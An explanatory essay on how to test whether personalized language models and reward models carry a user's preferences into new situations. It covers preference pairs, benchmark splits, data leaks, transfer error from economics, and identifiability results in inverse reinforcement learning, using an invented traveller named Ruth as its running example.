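# Measuring whether personalized AI models carry a user's preferences over to new situations

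## Personalized models and the data they learn from

A personalized model is a language model, or a model that scores text, whose output depends on information about the person using it. This information, called the user history, can include past messages, choices between answers, ratings and survey replies. Hundreds of millions of people now use AI services with some form of personalization, as Kirk, Liu and colleagues note in *PRISM-X* (2026). Much of what a personalized model does is easy to check because the history covers the case. For example, if a user has asked for metric units, the model should use them. It is much harder to check whether the model can work out what a user would want in a situation the history doesn't cover.

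Ruth, an invented user, has used the same assistant for a year. She has told it that she is vegetarian. She has also asked it to find her a train eleven times, always travelling alone, and each time she took the cheapest, even when that meant changing twice. Now she wants to go to Vienna with her father, who had a hip operation in the spring. The direct train costs €94 per person, and the one with two changes costs €51. The assistant has to work out which one she wants.

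Ruth's purchase history doesn't show which ticket she would want when her father is travelling with her. Her eleven cheap tickets could mean that she is short of money, that she doesn't mind changing trains, or that her clients only refund the lowest fare, and these explanations suggest different tickets for this trip. The assistant's guess matters because it determines which tickets Ruth sees. If the assistant searches forty connections and shows her three, it has ruled out the other thirty-seven before she chooses. If it leaves out the direct train, she may never learn that there was one, and when she buys the cheap ticket, her history gains a twelfth piece of evidence that she likes cheap tickets.

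### Ways to make a model depend on the user

The simplest way to personalize a model for Ruth is to write facts about her into the prompt. According to Kirk and colleagues, deployed assistants typically add a description of the user to the system prompt, the block of instructions that comes before the user's message. The description can be a few facts, such as age, gender and job, or a profile that another model has written from the user's past conversations. The model itself doesn't change, so an update to the description takes effect at once. But Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FleetPilot* that a long record brings in stale or contradictory material, while a short summary tends to lose minority preferences and recent ones. For example, a summary of Ruth's record might keep "prefers cheap trains" but drop "was travelling alone."

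Retrieval stores the whole record and fetches only the pieces that look relevant to the current question. The software turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar texts get similar numbers, and then picks the closest matches. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a version that fetches the user's three most similar past comparisons and adds them to the prompt. Retrieval therefore depends heavily on what counts as similar. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, a benchmark for adapting writing style, warn that embeddings often match texts by topic even when topic isn't what matters. A question about Vienna would bring back Ruth's old train searches. If she had once asked how to get an elderly aunt to a clinic without stairs, that conversation would be far more relevant, but the software might well miss it.

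ChatGPT's memory is a current example. In 2024 it was a list of saved notes, which the assistant mostly wrote when the user gave a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the system that began rolling out in 2026. A background process draws on many past conversations to write a description of the user and updates it over time, so a trip planned for July later becomes a trip taken in July. In the company's worked example, a user who has mentioned wildlife photography, strong air conditioning and quiet dinners asks for help with a few free days in Singapore. The assistant suggests a bird park and a night safari and treats the hotel's air conditioning as a hard requirement. The answer is good, but it relies only on preferences already on record. One of the tests OpenAI describes has the same form. A vegetarian user asks for meal ideas, and the tester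 checks whether the suggestions suit a vegetarian.

Outsiders can't easily find out what data a personalized assistant had about a user. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources, and says that the memory summary users can inspect is incomplete. Without a full record of that data, a tester can't tell whether the assistant inferred a preference or had already been given it. Company policy can also limit what an assistant stores. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude does not store topics such as health, religion or politics by default, so its memory probably contains the least information about some of the areas where people differ most.

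Fine-tuning puts the user's information into the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Retraining a large model for each person would cost far too much, so developers either freeze the model and train a small add-on for each user, called an adapter, or train one shared model and give each user a short set of numbers. Kirk and colleagues took the second approach. Their model puts ten artificial tokens in front of every prompt. It learns them from that user's ratings, as a weighted mix of components that all users share. A new user gets a generic set. Fine-tuning can pick up tastes that Ruth has never put into words. But with only a few interactions, Du and colleagues warn, the estimates are unstable and tend to fit incidental features of the examples, and developers have to train again when her tastes change. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*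 (2026) lists the same risk, along with the higher computing cost.

An assistant can also personalize how it chooses among responses without changing how it writes them. A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and scores how much people would like the response. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the personalized version as $r(x, y, u)$, where $u$ stands for the user. The assistant drafts several answers, the reward model scores them for Ruth, and Ruth gets the highest-scoring one. Because the reward model only chooses among the drafts, Ruth won't hear about the direct train unless one of them mentions it.

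Developers can train a separate reward model for each user, which in theory works best given enough data, but there rarely is enough. Most designs therefore share parts of the model across users. Some use a single model that takes the user's identifier as part of its input, while others give each user a few parameters of their own. Low-rank reward models are a compact form of the second design and treat each user as a blend of a few common scoring rules. Sharing lets the model learn about a user from similar users' data, but it also makes it harder to tell whether a correct prediction came from that user's data or from the other users' data.

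### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

Reward models usually learn from comparisons because people find it easier to compare responses than to score them. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that a rater may have no idea whether an answer is worth 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two answers is better. A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, with the one the user preferred labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". For personalization, each record must also identify the user. Standard training discards this information by merging everyone's choices, for instance by majority vote, and fitting a single reward model $r(x, y)$, as Dong and colleagues describe. PRISM, with ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, is one of the few public datasets that keep what personalization needs.

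The usual bridge from pairs to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also use to rank sports teams. The probability that a user prefers response A to response B is the logistic function, $\sigma$, of the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x, u) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ is short for $r(x, A, u)$, and $r_B$ for $r(x, B, u)$. Suppose a reward model trained on Ruth's eleven bookings gives the cheap train to Vienna a reward of 2.0 and the direct train 1.2. The difference is 0.8, and $e^{-0.8}$ is about 0.449, so the probability that she prefers the cheap train is 1/1.449, or about 0.69. Equal rewards would give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 3 would give 0.95.

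Rewards of 7.0 and 6.2 would also give 0.69, because the formula uses only the difference between them. A reward of 2.0 therefore does not measure an amount of satisfaction, and it cannot be meaningfully compared with Ruth's score for a soup recipe or another user's score for the same train.

Training adjusts the model so that the recorded choices become more probable. For each pair, the loss is $-\log P$ of the choice the user made. If Ruth takes the cheap train, the loss is $-\ln 0.69$, about 0.37. If she takes the direct one, it is $-\ln 0.31$, about 1.17, and the correction is larger. Ruth chose the cheap train every time, so widening the gap between cheap and expensive always lowers the loss further, however wide it already is. A model trained on those pairs for long enough will predict the cheap train with near certainty, even though Ruth showed this habit only when alone. One safeguard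 is to go through the data only once, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as the most common practice.

Training on the pairs for a single pass doesn't resolve which preference they reflect. "Ruth wants the cheapest train" and "Ruth wants the cheapest train unless someone with her has trouble walking" fit all eleven bookings equally well, but they imply different choices for Vienna.

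### How testers score the predictions

The most common measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen response the higher reward. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) counts a tie as a mistake. The pairs must be held out from training, since a model can get its training pairs right by memorizing them. Accuracy ignores the size of the gap between the two rewards. A model that gives Ruth's choice a probability of 0.51 gets the same credit as one that gives it 0.99, which is one reason *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends also checking calibration, or how well the model's confidence matches how often it is right.

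A model can score above the 50% expected from guessing without knowing anything about the user. Ma and colleagues built 2,830 pairs of answers in which one meets a particular user's criteria and the other deliberately avoids them, then ran off-the-shelf reward models on the pairs without any information about the user. The best model still picked the right answer 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject area. They suggest this is because personal criteria partly overlap with what people like in general. General answer quality may also have helped, since their human annotators rated the rejected answers 0.4 to 0.7 points lower for helpfulness on a five-point scale. A score of 100% is out of reach with real people, because they don't always make the same choice twice. Dong and colleagues therefore place the room for personalization between the accuracy of a model that ignores the user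 and the user's consistency with her own choices.

Pairs only test choices between ready-made answers. To grade free text, many researchers give a language model the question, one or two answers, often a description of the user, and instructions for reaching a verdict. This language-model judge is cheap and fast, but it has known biases, such as favouring an answer because of its position, so careful testers shuffle the order.

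A worse problem for personalization is that judges confuse a good answer with one that suits the particular user. Spohn and colleagues told a model to act as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about any user. A judge of personalization rated the result 1.78, against 0.81 for an ordinary answer. To address this, they make the preferences arbitrary. Each simulated user writes in a certain manner, such as enthusiastically, and a random draw decides which style of answer goes with that manner and whether the user likes or dislikes it. The judge scores only narrow points of style, and the reward multiplies each score by the user's preference for that style. These preferences average zero across draws and are independent of anything a model writes without looking at the user, so a model that ignores the user gets an average reward of zero, however biased the judge is. The method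 is less realistic as a result, because people's tastes are related to one another in ways that random draws are not.

Data from real users also gives little reason to trust an off-the-shelf judge. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), researchers recorded which outputs people liked from a system that writes personalized research reports. The test set had two liked outputs for every disliked one, so always answering "liked" would be right two times in three. Four judge models had the same material as the users, plus six worked examples, but none did significantly better than that.

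### Three things that can pass for a model of the user's preferences

A model can get Ruth's choices right without having worked out anything about what she wants. It might be doing one of these instead:

- Recalling a stated preference, which means applying something the user has already told it. Ruth once said that she is vegetarian, and the assistant finds a vegetarian restaurant in Vienna.
- Fitting the training pairs too closely, so that the model relies on some feature that merely happened to accompany her choices. Ruth's cheap trains all left before eight in the morning, and the model now puts early departures first at any price.
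- Predicting the average person, which means giving the answer that would suit most people. Most people travelling with someone who has just had a hip operation would take the direct train, so a model that recommends it is probably right about Ruth, and it would have recommended the same train to anybody.

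## What makes a test situation new

Ruth's trip to Vienna is new in at least two ways, because she hasn't booked this route before and has only ever booked for herself. To test whether a model can predict her choice, a tester needs a held-out context, which is a situation kept out of the model's data about her and used only for testing. Testers can hold out anything from a single pair of tickets to a whole area of life, and a model that does well on the pair of tickets may do poorly on a whole new area.

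### Five degrees of novelty

These degrees run roughly from the situations that Ruth's history covers best to those it covers worst.

1. New responses to a familiar kind of prompt. Ruth asks for a train to Graz, as she has before, and the model ranks two tickets that she has never compared.
2. A new prompt in the same domain. She asks for a night train, so she has to choose between a seat and a bunk as well as between prices.
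3. A later time. She asks for a train to Graz again, but two years have passed and she earns more.
4. A new domain. She asks for a hotel, or a phone contract.
5. A conflict between values that her history never set against each other. She wants to save money and she wants to spare her father two changes of train, and on the way to Vienna she can't do both.

A model can choose Ruth's tickets to Graz with the rule "take the cheapest," and the same rule may also work for the night train. Testing at a later time is a different problem, because the right answer to the same question may have changed. In a new domain, such as hotels, the tester asks a different question to find out whether something about Ruth, such as her willingness to put up with discomfort to save money, still holds.

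The conflict is the hardest case because knowing both values isn't enough. The direct train costs €86 more for Ruth and her father. A model could have learned that she likes low fares and cares about him and still be unable to predict whether she would pay the extra €86.

Surface similarity to earlier requests is not a reliable measure of how new a request is. The Vienna request involves a conflict that the user's earlier requests didn't, although it looks almost the same. Choosing a coach ticket for a trip alone probably involves the same choice between money and convenience that she has made eleven times, even though it looks like a new domain.

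### New users are a separate matter

Testers can also try a model on people absent from its training data, but it is easy to mistake results on new people for results on new situations. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) score their low-rank reward model, *LoRe*, separately on users seen and unseen in training. Seen accuracy is the share of new response pairs that the model gets right for users whose other choices helped to train it. Unseen accuracy is the same share for users who had no part in that training. For each unseen user, the model fits a small set of weights to a few of that person's choices and keeps everything else fixed.

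"Unseen" therefore describes the user, not the situation. In one experiment with simulated users, Bose and colleagues tested seen and unseen users on the same 1,000 prompts. With PRISM, they split 1,286 participants into two equal groups, then used half of each person's conversations for fitting and the other half for testing. If Ruth were an unseen user, the model might get five of her train bookings and have to predict the sixth. The Vienna example is the opposite, with a familiar user in an unfamiliar situation, so high accuracy on unseen users is little help in predicting what a model will do there.

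*What do Reward Models Memorize? (2026)* holds out whole users, putting all of a person's interactions on one side of the split, so that no one's preferences leak into the test. But the tester then has to give the model some history for each new person, or the test can only measure how well the model predicts preferences that people share. In *PEBS (2026)*, a reward model trained on the pooled choices of 1,113 PRISM participants picked the preferred answer 64% of the time for 278 others, even though this training gave it no way to tell those 278 people apart.

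### How far existing benchmarks go

*LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023), a widely used personalization benchmark, offers two ways to split the data. Each user has a profile of past items, such as product reviews with their star ratings, and the model has to produce the next output, such as the rating for a new review. In the user-based split, no user appears in both training and test. In the time-based split, each user's most recent items are used for the test and the older ones form the profile.

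The time-based split reaches the third degree, a later time, but the task stays the same. The model predicts ratings from earlier ratings and headlines from earlier headlines. The split also doesn't check whether anyone's tastes have changed, so a reviewer who gave everything five stars last year and still does counts as a test of a later time.

Researchers still use these splits. *Beyond Isolated Behaviors* (Wang, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested its method on the time-based version. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) used the time-based release of LongLaMP, a related benchmark for longer texts, and also kept the test users out of training. It chose the users with the longest histories, who averaged between 261 and 1,291 records depending on the task. Ruth has eleven bookings, so results on those users may be weak evidence about her.

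Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested new domains with *PersRM-R1*, a reward model that gets a sample of someone's writing and judges which of two texts better fits that person's style. They trained it on news articles, emails and essays, then tested it on blogs, interview transcripts and chat logs. All the test authors were new too. On a collection that included both familiar and unfamiliar genres, the larger version scored 94.6% in the familiar genres and 92.3% in the unfamiliar ones. Before this training, the same model scored 75.8% and 72.4%, so the unfamiliar genres were probably a little harder anyway, and most of what the model had learned about judging style carried over.

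That is encouraging, but the test covered only three authors and 439 pairs, and writing style may carry over more easily than other preferences. The test set used only the withheld genres, so the sample of each author's writing apparently came from those genres too. For Ruth, this would be like showing the model one of her hotel bookings and asking about another hotel, which is a smaller generalization than predicting her choice of hotel from her train bookings.

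*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards (2026)* holds out two Reddit forums and everyone who posted in them. If a model does worse on those forums, the cause could be the new users or the new topics. To separate the two effects, a tester needs results for all four combinations of old and new users with old and new topics.

| Test | What is new in the situation | New users? |
|---|---|---|
| Salemi and colleagues, user-based split | New items in the same task | Yes |
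| Salemi and colleagues, time-based split | Later items in the same task | No |
| Bose and colleagues, seen accuracy | New response pairs | No |
| Bose and colleagues, unseen accuracy | New response pairs | Yes |
| Li and colleagues, standard test | New texts in familiar genres | Yes |
| Li and colleagues, cross-domain test | New genres | Yes |
| *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Reddit test | New forums | Yes |

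Kirk and colleagues also ran an out-of-domain trial in *PRISM-X*. None of the splits in the table deliberately holds out a conflict between values. To build such a split for Ruth, a tester would train the model on choices where only the price varies and choices where only a companion's comfort varies, and reserve for the test every choice where the two conflict.

### Leaks that make a situation less new

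A leak lets information about the test answers reach the model in advance. The simplest kind comes from near-duplicate prompts. Suppose Ruth asks for the cheapest train to Graz on a Tuesday and again, in almost the same words, on a Friday. A random split may put Tuesday's request in training and Friday's in the test. The model then only needs to remember what she did the first time. Grouping requests that mean the same thing and holding out the whole group prevents this.

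Near-duplicates can also appear among the answers. Li and colleagues make some of their style-matched texts by taking a sample of an author's writing and replacing up to six words with synonyms. If the model is given the original as its sample, a program that counts shared words could find the match without analyzing style. A tester should leave such pairs out or report them separately.

Test data can also leak when pairs from a single conversation turn are split between training and test sets. In PRISM, people rate several answers to the same message, and *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) turns each set of answers into every possible pair, so four answers make six pairs. If the training data include Ruth's preferences for A over B and B over C, a test pair of A and C is hardly new. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference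 Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) therefore holds out whole turns. In a second dataset, where many simulated users judge the same answers, it holds out whole prompts, because a model could otherwise memorize which answer usually wins.

Holding out whole turns may not be enough to keep test preferences out of the training data. According to *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, the model that gives the best answer in PRISM's first turn continues the conversation. A second-turn training prompt that includes the conversation so far can therefore reveal which first-turn answer won. Holding out entire conversations prevents this.

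A language model that writes both the history and the test can leave its own traces in the text. For example, a tester might ask a model to write one answer for thrifty Ruth and another for a user who loves comfort. Eldagla and colleagues point out that if each simulated user gets specially written answers, a reward model can succeed by detecting whom an answer was written for. They instead generated 1,200 answers and had all their simulated users judge the same ones. On one split, a single scoring rule for all users then got only 52% of the pairs right, which suggests that the shortcut no longer worked.

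Sharing the answers doesn't remove every trace of the model that generated the text. Eldagla and colleagues also gave two language models identical instructions to write contrasting examples of six qualities, such as confidence and repetition. They measured the direction in which each quality moved a text's embedding. For repetition, the two models' directions were partly opposite. A tester who uses generated text should therefore have a different model, or preferably a person, write the test.

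Some leaks remain however the data is split. When Eldagla and colleagues reran LoRe's released code, they found that it stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected one as a list, so the model received the rejected responses in brackets and quotation marks. Held-out accuracy was about 98%. After they formatted both sides the same way, it fell to about 59%, no better than the reward model they had started from. They report that the LoRe team indicated in private correspondence that the problem had affected the published accuracies. Because the brackets marked the rejected response for every user, holding out new users wouldn't have exposed the error. Testers can look for this kind of leak by checking whether a simple program given only punctuation and length can beat chance.

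The last leak happens before anyone collects Ruth's history. If she posts restaurant reviews online, they may already be in a language model's pretraining data, the huge body of text used for its initial training. A time-based split doesn't prevent this, because even the latest review in her profile can be older than the model. LaMP draws on public material such as Amazon reviews, *Huffington Post* headlines and tweets from a dataset published in 2009.

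One remedy is to use private data. For one of their tasks, Salemi and colleagues chose a restricted collection of emails, which they considered unlikely to be in pretraining data. But researchers often skip such tasks. Wang and colleagues left this one out because the data aren't public, and *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* dropped a similar one because it needs a licence. The other remedy is to collect new choices after the model's training ends. This takes more work but lets the tester decide what the new situation will be.

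### Transfer error in economics

Economists often estimate a model from one set of choices, such as which insurance people buy, and use it to predict others. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, developed a way to measure how well this works. Suppose that a method learns a prediction rule $f$ from one or more training domains. Its error on a sample $S$ from another domain is

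$$e(f, S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(x, y) \in S} \ell(f(x), y)$$

$x$ describes a choice, $y$ is the person's actual answer, and $\ell$ is the penalty for predicting $f(x)$ when the answer is $y$, such as the squared difference between them. The transfer error is the average penalty.

Some domains are harder to predict than others, so Andrews and colleagues add two ratios. Normalized transfer error divides the transfer error by the lowest error among the compared methods when they are fitted directly to the test domain. Transfer deterioration divides the transfer error by the same method's error when it is fitted to the test domain. Suppose a model trained on Ruth's train bookings predicts what she will pay for a hotel with an average error of €30. The error would be €25 if the same model were fitted to her hotel bookings, and €20 for the best of the compared methods. The model's normalized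 transfer error is 30/20, or 1.5, and its transfer deterioration is 30/25, or 1.2. Low deterioration isn't enough by itself, since a model that is equally bad everywhere has a ratio close to 1.

A single pair of domains may be a lucky one. Andrews and colleagues had data from 44 groups of experimental subjects and treated each group as a domain. They trained each method on one group, tested it on another, and repeated this for all 1,892 ordered pairs. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of these errors is a forecast interval, a range that should contain the error in a domain nobody has observed yet. With $n$ observed domains, $r$ of them used for training each time, and an upper percentile of $\tau$, they prove that

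$$P(\text{the new error falls in the interval}) \geq 2\tau \, \frac{n - r}{n + 1} - 1$$

For 44 domains, one training domain and $\tau = 0.95$, the guarantee is 81%. It is lower than 90% because the interval comes only from pairs of observed domains. If we add the new domain to make 45, 2 out of every 45 pairs include it. In the worst case, all of those pairs give errors outside the interval, and the formula allows for this at both ends.

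The proof assumes that the new domain comes from the same pool as the old ones, as if all of them had been drawn at random. Andrews and colleagues also give a weighted version for a new domain from a different pool, but the analyst must be able to put an upper bound on how much the two pools differ.

### Which methods carried over

The subjects in these experiments had stated the guaranteed payment they would consider as good as a lottery ticket with two possible prizes. Andrews and colleagues compared two economic theories with two flexible algorithms at predicting these answers. Expected utility theory describes people's caution with a single number. Cumulative prospect theory uses four numbers to also account for people misjudging probabilities and treating losses differently from gains. The flexible algorithms were a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and kernel regression,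 which relies most on similar past examples. Such algorithms are often called black boxes because their rules are hard to interpret.

Within a domain, both black boxes had lower errors than both theories in 38 of the 44 groups. The margin was small, with prospect theory's error on average 1.06 times the random forest's. Across domains, the theories did better. The forecast interval for normalized transfer error ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The intervals overlap, so the random forest didn't always transfer worse, but its errors in bad cases were much larger.

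The black boxes fell behind mainly when the lotteries changed, not just the people. Thirty of the groups came from a study in different countries, and 29 of those answered questions about the same 27 lotteries. When Andrews and colleagues looked only at these 30 groups, the intervals for transfer error were nearly identical for all the methods. Statisticians call a change in the questions covariate shift and a change in people's answers to the same questions model shift.

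In an example from Andrews and colleagues, a person values an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. Expected utility theory and a decision tree can both fit that answer perfectly. The person then values a second lottery, which pays $20 with a probability of 10% and $10 otherwise, at $11. The theory predicts about $10.80. The tree has learned only the answer $3, so it predicts $3 again, even though the second lottery always pays at least $10.

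The black boxes did worst when some feature of the training data never varied. In three of the groups, every lottery had the same two prizes and only the probabilities varied. Andrews and colleagues fitted a simple rule to the results, which predicts that the random forest's error will be 5.47 times that of prospect theory after training on one of these groups, and 1.43 times otherwise. Ruth's history has the same defect, since she was alone on all eleven trips.

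### What this supports for language models

These results are a good reason not to treat accuracy in a familiar domain as evidence about a new one. They also suggest that testing on new users isn't enough. In the 30-country study, the people were new to each method but the questions were almost the same, and the theories and the black boxes did about equally well. A personalization benchmark that changes only the users might likewise fail to distinguish a model that has learned something general about people's choices from one that has only fitted its examples.

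Language models may not transfer as badly as random forests, though. The random forest was given only three numbers about each lottery and could only average answers in its training data. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about trains, money and hip operations, and PersRM-R1 lost only about two points in unfamiliar genres. The economic theories drew on decades of research on risk, and no comparably tested theory predicts what people will pay to spare a parent two changes of train. All four methods also predicted the answers of a whole group, whereas a personalized model has to predict one person's.

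Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, points to a similar result for programmes that pay poor families who meet certain conditions. Economic models gave better policy recommendations in new places than black-box models did. She adds that more evidence is needed on how broadly this holds. Language models that predict individual choices would be a natural next case to test.

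Such a study would need many domains. PersRM-R1's data cover six genres. With six domains and training on one at a time, the formula can't guarantee more than 43% coverage, even for an interval that runs from the smallest observed error to the largest. Guaranteeing 80% would take at least 19 domains, so the same people would have to make choices about trains, hotels, phone contracts and 16 other things. Even then, the basic guarantee wouldn't cover the Vienna trip, because a tester would pick it for being unlike the rest of Ruth's history.

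## When past choices settle what someone wants in a new case

A test built on the Vienna trip needs a right answer, and Ruth's eleven bookings may not provide one. People care about far more outcomes than their behaviour ever shows. The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of a scorpion in his bedroom. He doesn't want one there, but he has never had a chance to show this by running away from one. A machine that learns his values from his behaviour has to predict this value from the ones it has seen. He calls this the value generalization problem.

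He treats a value as a pair of an outcome and a number for how the person would judge that outcome if they encountered it. Under this definition, people can value things they have never thought about. $V$ is the full set of someone's values, and $S$ is the part they manage to communicate. A model can match $V$ everywhere inside $S$ and still be wrong about everything outside it.

Data about other people can fill some of the gaps. Spotify predicts what listeners will think of a band they have never heard, partly from what similar listeners like. De Font-Reaulx doubts that this works for highly personal situations, where other people's choices are a poor guide, and it can't work for events with no precedent. The problem also grows as assistants become more powerful. Software that only picks songs needs information about someone's taste in music, but an assistant that plans Ruth's trip needs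 information about how she feels about money, stairs and her father's hip.

### The argument that past choices aren't enough

The mathematical case for pessimism comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what someone wants from what they do. It represents a person's wants as a reward function, which gives a number to each step they take, depending on the situation, the action and what happens next. The probabilities of what happens next are called the dynamics of the environment. The argument goes like this:

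1. A model learns someone's reward function from choices made in one environment.
2. Several reward functions fit those choices, however many choices the model sees.
3. Whatever the true function is, some other function fits equally well and gives very different advice once the dynamics change.
4. The model has nothing else to tell these functions apart.
5. So the past choices don't settle what the person wants in the new environment.

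To see how the dynamics matter, suppose Ruth makes her connections on 90% of her cheap trips. An easygoing Ruth might give a cheap trip a value of 10 whether or not she gets stranded. An anxious Ruth might give it 20 when she makes her connections and −80 when she gets stranded. The average is 10 for both, since 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 80 = 10. If the direct train is worth 5 to each, both will book the cheap trip every time. Now she travels with her father, who walks slowly, and the chance of missing a connection rises to 50%. The cheap trip is still worth 10 to the easygoing Ruth, but it is worth −30 to the anxious one, who will take the direct train. A thousand more bookings for Ruth alone wouldn't have revealed the difference, because each depends only on the average, which is the same for both.

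*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that this problem is general. In the paper's example, an agent moves around a slippery grid. When it steps right, it lands directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each landing, while another gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so both make stepping right attractive. If the floor stops being slippery, the agent always lands directly to the right, which the first function still rewards but the second punishes.

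They measure the distance between reward functions based on how much someone could lose by pursuing the wrong one. The maximum distance is 1. If the dynamics change even slightly, in even one situation, every group of reward functions that fit the same behaviour contains two at a distance of 1. They prove a similar result for changes in how heavily the person discounts the future.

An earlier theorem, from Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, shows how much freedom is left. Let $\tau_1$ be the old dynamics and $\tau_2$ the new ones, and let $L(s, a)$ be any number at all for each situation $s$ and action $a$. For any true reward function, there is another one, $R_2$, that fits the same behaviour under the old dynamics and satisfies

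$$\sum_{s'} \tau_2(s' \mid s, a) \, R_2(s, a, s') = L(s, a) \quad \text{wherever the old and new dynamics differ}$$

Here $s'$ is what happens next and $\tau_2(s' \mid s, a)$ is its probability, so the left side is the average reward for taking action $a$ in the new environment. In other words, whatever average rewards we choose for the actions whose results have changed, some reward function that fits the person's past behaviour will produce them.

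### What the theorems assume

These theorems make the learner's task easier than a real assistant's in some ways. They assume unlimited data and a correct account of how people's choices follow from their wants, while a real assistant might have only eleven bookings and a rough account.

In other ways they are harsh, because they let the reward depend in any way on what happens next. Skalse and Abate note that their result about changed dynamics would no longer apply if the reward could depend only on the situation and the action. But that restriction would be a strange assumption about Ruth, who presumably cares whether she ends up stranded.

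A tester can also learn more from comparisons between complete sequences of events than from Ruth's bookings, which are choices between gambles because she doesn't know whether she will make her connections. For example, the tester could tell the two Ruths apart by asking whether she would rather pay for the direct train or save the money and get stranded. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons between sequences of every length would determine the reward for every step that is possible in the environment. Their proof assumes that people's mistakes follow the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model. Data from several environments, such as bookings on both reliable and unreliable lines, can also help.

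The argument's biggest omission is prior knowledge about people, which makes its fourth step the weakest. Skalse and Abate discuss this in an appendix. Assumptions about the true reward function aren't enough, because for every reward function there is a misleading one that fits the same behaviour, and the learner has to rule out the misleading ones too. Suppose there is a 95% probability that a person's true reward function belongs to some set of plausible ones. Suppose also that all the functions in the set that fit her history agree about the new case. A learner that considers only this set will then be right about the new case at least 95% of the time.

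A language model has read enough about people that it should be able to rule out many of the twins. For example, nobody likes moving diagonally but hates moving straight ahead. But some travellers are easygoing and others are anxious, so the model can't determine from general knowledge which kind Ruth is. The theorems therefore show that generalization has to rest on something besides the choices, not that it is hopeless. How far it can go depends on how much the remaining plausible explanations differ in their predictions.

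### Inferring values from other values

De Font-Reaulx thinks this extra ingredient is the structure of human values. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either, because it would threaten things the cousin surely values, such as health. People want many things because of what those things lead to. Given what someone ultimately cares about and believes, a model can predict how they would value an outcome that has never come up.

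His formula for the value of an outcome $o$ is

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

Here $r(o)$ is how much the person values the outcome for its own sake, and the $x_i$ are other outcomes that it makes more or less likely. The impact on one of them is the difference between what the person expects with $o$ and without it:

$$\text{Impact}(o, x) = \big[V(x)P(x \mid o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x \mid o)\big] - \big[V(x)P(x \mid \neg o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x \mid \neg o)\big]$$

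De Font-Reaulx's example is Miriam, who is deciding whether to get a flu vaccination. Suppose she gives flu a value of −100 and no flu a value of 0, and thinks her risk of flu is 0.1 if she gets vaccinated and 0.4 if she doesn't. Her expected value is −100 × 0.1 = −10 with the vaccination and −100 × 0.4 = −40 without it, so the vaccination's impact is −10 − (−40) = +30. If she doesn't care about vaccination for its own sake, its total value is also 30. If she dislikes needles and gives vaccination itself a value $r(o)$ of −5, the total is 25. If she is already immune, the vaccination doesn't change her risk and its impact is zero.

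The probabilities are Miriam's own beliefs, so a model that knows her values but not her beliefs can still be wrong about what she wants. They must also describe what she thinks vaccination would cause. If frail people get vaccinated more often, flu might be just as common among vaccinated people as among unvaccinated people, but that wouldn't make the vaccine useless to her. De Font-Reaulx therefore says the full version should use the probabilities that would result from an intervention.

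This answers the more extreme versions of the pessimistic argument well. It explains how someone can confidently predict a preference without any relevant choices, and it works for a vaccine that didn't exist when Miriam's history ended. But the examples are easy because almost everyone wants to avoid scorpions and flu. A model could get them right without any information specific to Macron's cousin or Miriam. Ruth's preference about the Vienna trip depends on how much she cares about €86 compared with her father's comfort, and the formula needs those values as inputs.

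### The same choice for different reasons

De Font-Reaulx also wants to make the reverse inference, from a person's choices to their underlying values. If we see Miriam getting vaccinated, he says, we can infer that she values being vaccinated, and from this that she values not having flu. This inference is much less secure, because people can make the same choice for different reasons.

Suppose Daniel also gets vaccinated every autumn. He doesn't much mind being ill, but he has a baby daughter and doesn't want to infect her. He assigns a value of −100 to her catching flu, and thinks her risk is 0.1 if he gets vaccinated and 0.4 if he doesn't. So vaccination is worth +30 to him, the same as it is to Miriam.

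One year the vaccine runs out, and a pharmacy offers tablets instead. The tablets protect the person who takes them just as well, but don't stop them from passing on the virus. They also cause a mild headache, which Miriam and Daniel both value at −5. The tablets are worth 30 − 5 = 25 to Miriam, so she takes them. They do nothing for Daniel's daughter, so they are worth −5 to him and he declines.

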